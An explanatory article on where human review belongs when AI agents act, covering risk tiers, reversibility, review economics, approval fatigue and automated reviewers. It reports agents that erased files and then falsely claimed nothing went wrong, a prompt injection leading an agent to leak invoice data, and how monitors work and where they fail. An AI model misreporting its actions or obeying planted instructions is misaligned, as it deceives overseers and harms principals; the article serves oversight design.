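# Where human review belongs when AI agents write, handle email and run infrastructure

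## From assistants that advise to agents that act

An AI assistant, such as a chatbot, produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent takes actions through software tools, such as saving a document, sending an email or changing a database record. Organisations now use agents to write and publish, to sort and answer email, and to run servers and databases. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which of these powers to give it and when a person should check its work.

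Suppose a customer complains to an online shop that it charged her twice for a £40 kettle, and she wants the second payment back. An employee passes her message to an AI system and writes "deal with this complaint". The job involves a document (a note for the shop's files on what went wrong), an email (the reply to the customer) and a database (the payment record, where a change triggers the refund).

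Suppose the system misreads the record and wrongly calculates a refund of £400. An assistant gives the employee a draft reply containing that figure. He may notice the error when he reads the draft, or when he types the figure into the payment system himself. An agent with access to email and the payment system can make the refund and send the reply before anyone has checked either. Nobody had to plan for the employee's decision when the system only wrote drafts, because a draft has no effect until someone uses it. An agent can act without that decision unless someone builds in a step that requires it.

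*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, also distinguishes chatbots, whose harm often comes from people acting on their output, from agents, which can cause harm directly. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, places the change at the level where "failures become actions rather than advice". An employee using an assistant has the chance to check each piece of work at their own pace, although someone in a hurry can paste a draft without reading it, and bad advice can lead even a careful person to a bad decision. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that an agent, by contrast, can "work on a problem for you for hours, days".

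### The terms

The shop is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. A *tool call* is one operation the agent requests from other software. Handling the complaint might take six tool calls: open the customer's message, look up the order, read the refund policy, save the note, change the payment record, and send the reply. Larger jobs take many more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that one instruction to Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, led to about ten actions on average and sometimes over a hundred.

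*Authority* is what the principal has permitted the agent to do, as distinct from what the agent is technically able to do. The shop may intend the agent to touch only this customer's order, even though the agent's password gives it access to every order in the database. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between access and permissions. A system's access is the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions are its authorisations to take specific actions, such as starting a payment.

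*Autonomy* is how far an agent acts within its authority without a person deciding. It is independent of the range of things the agent can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Another agent may have many tools and still ask before using them.

A *review point* is a fixed moment when work stops, or someone samples it, so that a person can check it. The shop could have a manager read every reply just before it is sent, or read ten of that week's replies on Friday afternoon.

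Economists developed the terms "principal" and "agent" for people who work under contract, and the terms fit software imperfectly. One practical difference, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), is that a manager can find out in conversation whether a human subordinate has understood the job. A clerk who has spent a year at a shop has also picked up unwritten rules, such as never admitting legal liability in a reply. The shop has to state such rules to an agent in advance.

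The instruction "Deal with this complaint" leaves open whether to pay, how much to apologise and which records to change. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who delegate this loosely hand over discretion along with the task. In the same study, 73 experienced users assessed ways in which agents depart from what people expect of them, and the failures they rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These are the perceptions of a small group and do not measure how often people miss failures. They are still a reason to decide beforehand when the employee will check the agent's work, rather than rely on him to sense that something has gone wrong.

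### Five roles for the person

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by varying only the user's role and keeping the model, its tools and the request the same. Their example is a research report on the economic effects of AI. Here are the same levels applied to the complaint.

| Level and role | Who does what | The complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The person plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The employee looks up the order, decides on the refund and has the agent tidy a paragraph of his reply |
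| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the person can take over any part at any time | The agent searches the payment history while the employee writes the reply; he corrects its note directly |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and turns to the person for direction and preferences | The agent asks how generous the shop wants to be and revises the reply to match |
| 4. Approver | The agent stops only at obstacles it cannot resolve and for consequential actions | The agent prepares the refund and the email and waits for a yes |
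| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision; the person can read logs and switch it off | The agent pays, replies and closes the case; the employee can read about it afterwards |

Consultants and approvers are easy to confuse because both answer an agent's questions, but they differ in how much is already decided when the agent asks. An agent asks a consultant what a reply should achieve, so the consultant can shape the result, whereas it asks an approver to sign off on a finished reply.

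In this scheme, a more autonomous agent is not necessarily a better one. Feng and colleagues think the operator's role suits high-stakes work that demands expertise, and the approver's role suits tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They see few good cases for the observer's role. Two are closed environments, where the agent's actions cannot reach the outside world, and work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. They leave unsolved the problem that approvers may say yes without reading. They note that an approver's agent carries similar risks to an observer's when a simple yes is all that separates the two.

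Real products can span several levels. Staufer and colleagues applied the scheme to their 30 products using public documents up to the end of 2025, without testing the products themselves. They placed ordinary turn-by-turn chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 to 5. With tools for building business agents, an employee chooses the agent's triggers and limits during setup. Once running, the agent often works at levels 3 to 5. In six of the 30 products, an event such as a new email or a database change can start the agent, which then carries out the task with no person involved, as it would if a shop automated its handling of complaints.

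A single chat window can also span several levels. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can both answer questions and act on websites, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will trigger real actions. It therefore makes more sense for the shop to set a level for each task than for the agent as a whole. The shop could let the agent look up orders unsupervised, require approval before any refund, and keep the employee as operator for the wording of an apology.

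### What an agent can do and what it may do

The five roles describe how involved a person is, but they do not help the shop choose between them. Zheng and colleagues criticise the scheme for this, since it has no procedure for judging what an agent can do or what its mistakes would lead to. They propose rating each system twice, once for its capability and once for the autonomy the company allows it.

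An agent's capability limits how much autonomy it can have. Within that limit, reviewers choose a level by asking how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it, who would answer for it and what safeguards exist. If the risk is still too great under full human control, the company should not deploy the application in that form. Similarly, an employee may be able to do a task alone but still need a signature, or may be free to act within a narrow area.

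ExxonMobil runs two systems one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in the data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out a whole repair, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other systems that depend on the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company limits it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues accept running a system at its highest level of autonomy where a company understands the risks and manages them well. The two cases show that a company can work with the restriction, but the researchers do not report error rates with and without it, so we can't tell how much harm it prevents.

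An agent's capability and its permissions should be judged separately. Capability tests measure how often an agent succeeds, but permission depends on what happens when it fails. The shop may refuse to let an agent send apologies, even if it writes them better than anyone there, because one careless sentence could commit the shop to paying damages. It might let a much cruder program sort complaints by topic all night without supervision, since a wrong label takes a few seconds to correct. Capability also changes with each new model, while the shop's tolerance for a wrong payment stays the same. A rule that ties permission to capability would therefore widen the agent's powers at every upgrade without anyone having decided to.

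In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that methods for making AI more reliable lower the failure rate, but that none can yet ensure the reliability that critical uses require. Agents have improved quickly since then. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, published in September 2026, concludes that public evidence shows agents can take a wider range of actions and have become more competent, though unevenly, but does not establish that agents in general can work reliably unattended in open-ended settings.

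### How far authority has already moved

People are handing over authority anyway. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models. It draws on data from Claude Code and the public API, through which other companies build products on Claude. The Claude Code data includes whole sessions, but only from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. The API data covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine only individual tool calls and could not link them into sequences.

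By default, Claude Code at the time required users to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops).

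Anthropic's explanation for the two trends is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That fits the data, but so do other explanations. Some users may have finally changed a setting they never liked, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Not every interruption is meant to stop the agent from making a mistake, either. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

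The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on harder work, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

These seemingly reassuring numbers have several limitations. Anthropic used Claude to make the classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of involvement as an upper bound. But customers may also have people check the work at a later stage that is not visible in the API data. Some of the calls probably came from tests and simulations. All of them were to one provider's models, and nearly half were for software engineering, where, unlike with a letter, people can run the program to see whether it works.

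The 0.8% figure is the most likely to mislead because it is a share of tool calls, and programming work fills the sample with small file edits that are easy to reverse. The study's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which accounts for one call in six in the shop's complaint.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". When its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, though it could still be right. Zheng and colleagues see the same kind of gap as a deliberate choice by the people accountable for the result. The disagreement is about how much harm an occasional failure does, which differs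 between a line of code and a payment.

Practice has changed since February. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August, the company made review by a separate model the default on several plans. Anthropic's later study found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions in which people used Claude Code to operate software grew from 14% to 21%, and the share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. In a typical session, people still made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it.

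For the shop, "how" includes which record to change and what to tell the customer. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) find in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that developers tend to bury such choices in an agent's instructions and technical settings. The researchers want teams to write these choices down as requirements, including how control returns to a person. The shop would need separate entries for the note, the email and the payment record, each stating whether the agent may act and, if so, who checks what and when.

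## Sorting an agent's actions by the damage a mistake would do

The complaint involves only the note, the email and the payment record, but an agent with the shop's passwords may also be able to cancel orders, change prices or export the customer list. Sorting its actions starts with a list of every tool call it could make, including those nobody expects it to need, because a mistake can involve any of them.

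Each line of the list should describe a call together with its arguments (the values the agent fills in, such as a file name). *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026), a study of when a small AI model should hand a step to a stronger one, points out that two similar calls can differ in a single argument and have different consequences. A command to delete orders does little harm if it names one cancelled order, but it is a disaster if the agent leaves out the order number and the software deletes every order. If the shop's software can't tell these two calls apart, the whole tool needs the grade of the more harmful call.

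The damage a mistake does depends on four things: whether someone can reverse it, whether it affects people outside the organisation, how sensitive the data is, and how many things it changes at once. These vary independently, so an action that changes nothing can still be risky. When Anthropic had Claude score tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. These are one model's estimates, but the order makes sense because a company can withdraw a faulty fix but can't take back a diagnosis once a stranger has seen it. Anthropic also notes that the same upload of program code can be routine or a leak, depending on where it goes. Scale matters because a wrong price on one kettle costs a shop a few pounds, while the same error across the whole catalogue could cost it a month's income.

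### Reversibility depends on the set-up

A deleted customer record may stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, survive only in last night's backup, or be gone for good, and the same tool call can lead to any of these outcomes. A *reversible action* is one whose effects someone can fully undo with little effort or expense in the system as it stands, so an organization has to check its own systems before calling an action reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, lists deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. The backup also has to be separate, because a copy inside the same database is lost if the database is deleted, and an agent may erase a copy that its own password can delete as part of the same mistake.

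*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the principal must already have the power to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. The mistaken £400 refund meets only the first condition. The shop has a record of what it paid, but it needs the customer or the bank to return the money, and the customer has already seen it arrive.

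Their experiments show how an apparent undo can fail. In one, they typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. This restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a box with formatting was lost in all three. In another experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work in all four test files. Merging the versions kept the colleague's paragraph, but when both edits had touched the same line, the merging program made no change and left the conflict unresolved. The tests were small and used files made for the purpose, so they don't show how often recovery fails.

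The shop can also make an action more reversible, which reduces the damage from a mistake even if the agent is no better at reading payment records. On its architecture blog, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends capturing the state of a system before an agent acts, so that operators can recover from a wrong action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes "write staging", in which the agent writes to a draft or pending record and a separate step makes the change official. If the shop's refunds waited in a list until five o'clock, an employee who noticed the extra zero at three could cancel the payment at no cost.

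### How published schemes compare

Most published schemes classify actions by reversibility and some measure of impact, then assign a form of review to each class. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own, and carries out medium-risk actions but notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval. A waiting action needs a time limit, after which it goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, so that the agent doesn't stall when the first reviewer is away.

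Government advice agrees that actions in the top tier need human approval. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, calls for it at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises similar advice from American and Australian cyber-security agencies, which also prioritise reversibility over efficiency gains.

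The notify tier is harder to use well. A notification helps only if someone reads it while the mistake is still easy to reverse, so it suits a changed delivery address better than a sent email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier in which the user has a short window, such as 30 seconds, to cancel an action before it becomes final. This helps only if the user is watching the screen.

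Safin and Balta sort agents by what they can reach, in five levels of what they call agency:

- Level 1: the agent works only with text that someone gives it.
- Level 2: it can use safe internal tools, such as a program that finds missing fields in a form.
- Level 3: it can read outside sources but not change them.
- Level 4: it can make changes that are cheap to roll back, such as drafts and pending records.
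- Level 5: it can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

Approval does not alter the level, because a payment is just as hard to reverse after a manager has signed it off.

Schemes can disagree about the same action. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and put any message intended for outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the stored copy. Safin and Balta rate email at level 4, which they define as easily reversible, in their example of a public body whose agent forwards incoming documents to the responsible department. They reason that whoever receives a misdirected document will correct the error, but a customer who receives someone else's bank details can't do that. If the shop grades the effect on outsiders separately, it can list emails to colleagues and emails to customers as different actions, which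 resolves the disagreement.

Both schemes rank reading below changing things, but an agent that has read confidential data can leak it with its next call. Waghmare and Sufi therefore raise any call that could send data out to R4 once the agent has read data in the same session, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared it with a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. In the 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, their rule would have paused that action for approval every time, and the simpler rule 18 times. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the simpler rule. The 11 attacks that the simpler rule missed were caught only by treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, because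 the address an agent requests can contain data, so the result supports that precaution more than the scheme as a whole.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades whole systems instead of single actions. It places its sample tool-using agent in the high-risk tier, mainly because the agent can reach outside services and data can leave through them. Such a grade can help a company decide how closely to examine a project before launch, but the shop can't use it to decide whether to treat an order lookup differently from a refund.

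### Disagreement between graders

Labels from a tool's maker are a useful start, but they don't replace an organization's own grading. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a maker can label a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from the grades they had assigned themselves for 118. In 20 cases, the maker's labels would have let through a call that their grades would have sent for approval. Their grades are also provisional. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 tools received the same class and 67 a stricter one, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

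Reviewers also differ in how much risk they tolerate. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers and grade 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real colleagues may agree more or less, but it would be sensible for two people at the shop to grade the list separately and discuss the lines where they differ.

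Rare calls need as much care as common ones. Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but the share is larger among tools. Of the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's list, 203 change something, and 115 of those are irreversible according to the draft grades.

### Twelve actions graded

The table applies the AWS tiers to the shop and adds "withhold" for powers the agent should not have. The grades are illustrative and assume that documents keep a version history, that deleted messages stay in a bin for 30 days, that the shop can rebuild its test database from a script, and that its production database (the live one, with real orders) has no separate backup.

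| Action | Reversible? | Reaches outsiders? | Data | Number affected | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing** | | | | | |
| Save a draft in a shared folder | Yes | No | Ordinary | One document | Act |
| Rewrite a page of the staff handbook | Yes, if nobody has edited it since | No | Ordinary | One page | Notify |
| Publish a product page | Partly: readers may already have seen it | Yes | Ordinary | Every visitor | Approve |
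| **Email** | | | | | |
| Archive a message | Yes | No | Personal | One message | Act |
| Reply to a customer | No | Yes | Personal | One person | Approve |
| Write to the whole mailing list | No | Yes | Personal | Thousands of people | Approve |
| Empty the bin | No | No | Personal | Thousands of messages | Withhold |
| **Infrastructure** | | | | | |
| Read the server's error log | Nothing to reverse | No | May include customer details | One file | Act |
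| Delete the test database | Yes | No | Invented | One database | Act |
| Restart the web server | Mostly: the site returns in minutes but loses some orders | Yes | Ordinary | Every current visitor | Approve |
| Change a customer's delivery address | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Once the parcel leaves | Personal | One customer | Notify |
| Delete the production database | No | Yes | Personal and financial | Every customer | Withhold |

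The two database deletions differ only in the name of the database, but they are at opposite ends of the scale. The shop loses almost nothing by not letting the agent empty the bin, because the mail system empties it automatically after 30 days. If the shop also stopped the agent from replying to customers, the agent would be much less useful.

The four properties should not be averaged into one score. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) contains a short proof of the problem with averaging. Suppose each property gets a safety score from 0 to 1, with equal weight. An action that scores 1 on three properties and 0 on the fourth averages 0.75, so it ranks above an action that scores 0.7 on all four, despite failing completely on one. It is safer to let the worst property set the minimum grade, as Waghmare and Sufi do with an action's effects,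 and then check whether the other properties require a stricter one.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that sorting actions into too few grades blocks safe ones, while too many grades are a burden to keep up to date.

### When a review is worth its cost

The tiers don't settle exactly which actions a person should review, but a simple calculation helps. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, *d* the *catch rate* (the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops), and *c* the cost of one review.

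Without a review, the shop expects to lose p × L per action. With one, it still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average through the mistakes that the reviewer misses, and it pays c for the review. The review therefore prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, and it pays when:

**p × d × L > c**

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper about software that reads financial documents, shows that review is better than immediate acceptance when q < 1 − r − c/L. Here q is the probability that an item is correct, and r is the probability that it is still wrong after review. Substituting 1 − p for q and p × (1 − d) for r gives the test above. A reviewer can also introduce errors, for instance by changing a refund that was right, and a fair catch rate would subtract these.

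Here are three cases. All the figures are illustrative, apart from one catch rate that comes from an experiment.

An agent that archives email picks the wrong message 2% of the time, and each mistake costs $1 in time spent searching. A reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and each review costs $0.50. The review prevents an expected loss of one cent (2% × 50% × $1), which is less than it costs. Even if the agent got every message wrong, the review would only break even.

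**Sending an email to a client.** The error rate, catch rate and review cost are the same, but a wrong email costs $500 on average. The review prevents $5 of expected loss for $0.50, so it is well worth doing. The mistakes the reviewer misses leave another $5 of expected loss.

Suppose an agent regularly deletes old test databases, and one request in 1,000 names the production database by mistake. Deleting it would lose $500,000, and an engineer's review costs $10. If the engineer catches 13.6% of these mistakes, the rate Anthropic measured when paid testers met a dangerous command, each review prevents an average loss of $68 (0.1% × 13.6% × $500,000). That is more than the review costs, but it still leaves an expected loss of $432 per request.

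The test shows whether a review is better than none, but not whether the reviewed action is safe enough to allow. Even a reviewer who caught 90% of mistakes would leave an expected loss of $50 per request. The shop should either deny the agent permission to delete the production database or make the loss recoverable. If a separate, tested backup cut the damage from $500,000 to $20,000, the expected loss without any review would fall from $500 to $20. A review would then prevent only $2.72 of that loss and would no longer be worth $10. On these figures, the backup reduces the expected loss far more than the reviewer does, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

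### Where the calculation misleads

At the start, *p* and *L* are guesses. The shop can improve its estimate of *p* from trial runs and logs of past work, but often it only needs to know whether *p* is above the break-even error rate. Rearranging the formula gives that rate as c ÷ (d × L). For the client email it is 0.2%, or one wrong email in 500. An employee who has seen two bad drafts in the last hundred therefore has good reason to keep the review, whether the true rate is 1% or 3%.

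*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applied the same reasoning to AI reviewers checking AI-written briefs. A full check took 27 minutes and an error that escaped wasted 10 hours, so checking saved time when the error rate exceeded 4.5%. When the reviewers knew the true rate, almost all of them checked either everything or nothing, switching close to the break-even point. At an error rate of 5%, where the two choices used nearly the same amount of time on average, 54% of reviews covered every line. The experiment used a Claude model and didn't directly test how people review, but it shows how much a sensible amount of checking depends on knowing the error rate.

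*L* is harder to estimate. Nobody at the shop can say how much a careless admission of liability would cost. When there is no evidence for a sum of money, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends using severity classes instead. Anthropic used a severity scale to grade harm in coding sessions: 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code.

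Estimates of *L* also tend to leave out how errors spread. If the agent saves a note with the wrong order number and consults it for the customer's next complaint, it makes a second mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this spread in a simple model. If errors didn't spread, the best policy would be to review every action when the expected harm of an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. When errors do spread, it makes sense to review about a fifth of actions if the expected harm is a third of the review cost, and almost all of them if it is 80%. The exact shares depend on how fast errors spread, for which the paper uses an illustrative rate, and the model assumes that a reviewer catches every mistake.

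Averages describe rare, large losses poorly. The $432 average for a request to delete a database combines many requests that cost nothing with a rare one that costs $500,000. Over 1,000 independent requests, the chance of losing the production database at least once is about 63% without review and 58% with it. A large company might survive that loss, but the shop would probably close. The shop should therefore first decide which single losses it could not survive, then either withhold the powers that could cause them or make the losses recoverable, regardless of the average.

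The catch rate and the cost depend on who does the review. The marketing newsletter chiefmartec contrasts an intern who spends 15 seconds ticking a box with an expert who spends 45 minutes on a difficult decision. Both count as a "human in the loop". The newsletter suggests more effort where the answer is uncertain and more expertise where the consequences are serious. The shop should work out the test separately for each possible reviewer, because the cheapest may catch very few mistakes.

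The formula also assumes that reviews don't affect one another, but they compete for the same attention. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further one. With that number set at 25, sending the reviewer all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, including those that nobody reviewed. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue built into the simulation, and that only a study of real reviewers could show what share of actions is best to review. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling delays. Time spent on one draft delays the others, so as the queue grows, the reviewers in its model skip more drafts and check the rest less thoroughly.

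Suppose the shop's employee reviews 40 client emails a day, and the shop asks him to approve 200 archived messages as well. The new approvals cost $100 of his time and prevent $2 of expected loss. If they also tire him so much that he catches only 30% of the mistakes in client emails instead of 50%, each email review prevents $3 of loss instead of $5, and the shop loses another $80 a day. The shop would do better to rank reviews by how much loss each prevents per minute of his time, start at the top, and stop before he is too tired to read carefully.

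## What human review catches in plans, single actions and finished work

Whether a review is worth doing depends on the share of mistakes it catches, and reviewers can catch only the mistakes that show in the material they review. When the agent handles the complaint about the kettle, the shop's employee could review its plan, each step as it comes, or the finished job.

In *plan review*, a person approves or rejects the agent's planned steps before it takes any of them. In *action approval*, a person approves or rejects one tool call just before it runs. *After-the-fact review* means checking all or a sample of the completed actions. The shop could also put an *automated reviewer* between the agent and its tools. This separate model allows each call, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

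| Form of review | What the reviewer has to go on | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | The intended steps, in ordinary language | Mistakes in carrying them out |
| Action approval | One tool call and its arguments | Earlier steps, and often the effect of the call |
| After-the-fact review | The actual result | Anything outside the sample or the records |
| Automated reviewer | Usually the user's instructions and the calls so far | Whatever the user meant but never wrote down |

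A plan shows whether the agent has understood the job. If the agent plans to offer the customer a voucher when she wants her money back, the employee can correct that with one decision. But approving a good plan, such as "refund the second payment", doesn't stop the agent from later misreading £40 as £400. A request to approve the payment itself would show the wrong amount, though the employee would have to know the right one to notice. Reading the finished case on Friday would also reveal the error, but only after the money had gone.

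A person can also check a long job partway through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early error may already have spread.

After-the-fact review needs a record that doesn't come from the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Most users noticed the harm at once, but 10% found out only later, and the damage was at least partly unrecoverable in 40% of the cases with a known outcome.

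Holding changes back until someone accepts them makes a late review more useful. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this, so a person can inspect the actual changes at the end of a job and discard them. They tried it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. The test didn't measure how often a real person would spot the damage. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary set-up and interrupted the user less. Holding back a change can't recover a password that the agent has already read and sent elsewhere, so the system asks the user before letting the agent open sensitive files.

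### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Sometimes no single step looks wrong. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from one supplier contains a *prompt injection*, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that it will follow someone else's instructions. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor.

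The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. Plan review would not catch the problem either, because the copied rows were never part of the plan, and review of the finished work would find it only after the auditor had the file.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

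| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

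Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence as well added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The gain disappeared in cases that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 unsafe requests out of 30 with each of the two fullest versions. People also became slightly more reluctant to approve legitimate requests, so some of the added safety came from refusing more.

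The researchers also tested software that traces which earlier files each new file came from. It flagged 107 of 120 violations. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, attack runs that ended in an unauthorised result fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The software depends on a complete record. When the researchers removed part of the log, the share of violations spread over several steps that it caught fell from 86% to 64%. The shop could have such software handle the clear cases and pass a request to the employee when the record has a gap.

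### One dangerous command among many

Action approval is the usual form of review in commercial products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found it in 15 of the 21 products they examined in April 2026. It is also the form most prone to *approval fatigue*, in which many similar requests make reviewers less attentive.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 data. The gap is consistent with reviewer fatigue but doesn't prove it. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they found a mistake. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that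 let certain commands run without approval, which also hints at fatigue. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands.

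About 17% of testers refused the command when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat as the number of prompts grew.

It would be natural to hope that people catch what the model misses, but the overlap between the two gives little support for that:

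- Both stopped 137 commands.
- The automated reviewer alone stopped 800.
- People alone stopped 6.
- Neither stopped 110.

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, or about 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands it stopped, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people too. Having a person approve every command in addition to the automated review would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they received only a few difficult cases, but this experiment did not test that.

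### How the automated reviewer decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, search them and edit those inside the project folder without review by the model. People can usually inspect and reverse these edits. The model reviews other calls, such as web requests and most system commands. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block when in doubt. If it would block the call, it examines the same material again and reasons before deciding.

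The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could sway the decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages because an attacker could plant instructions there. But this means that if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the model can't check whether the agent found it in a search or made it up.

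A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

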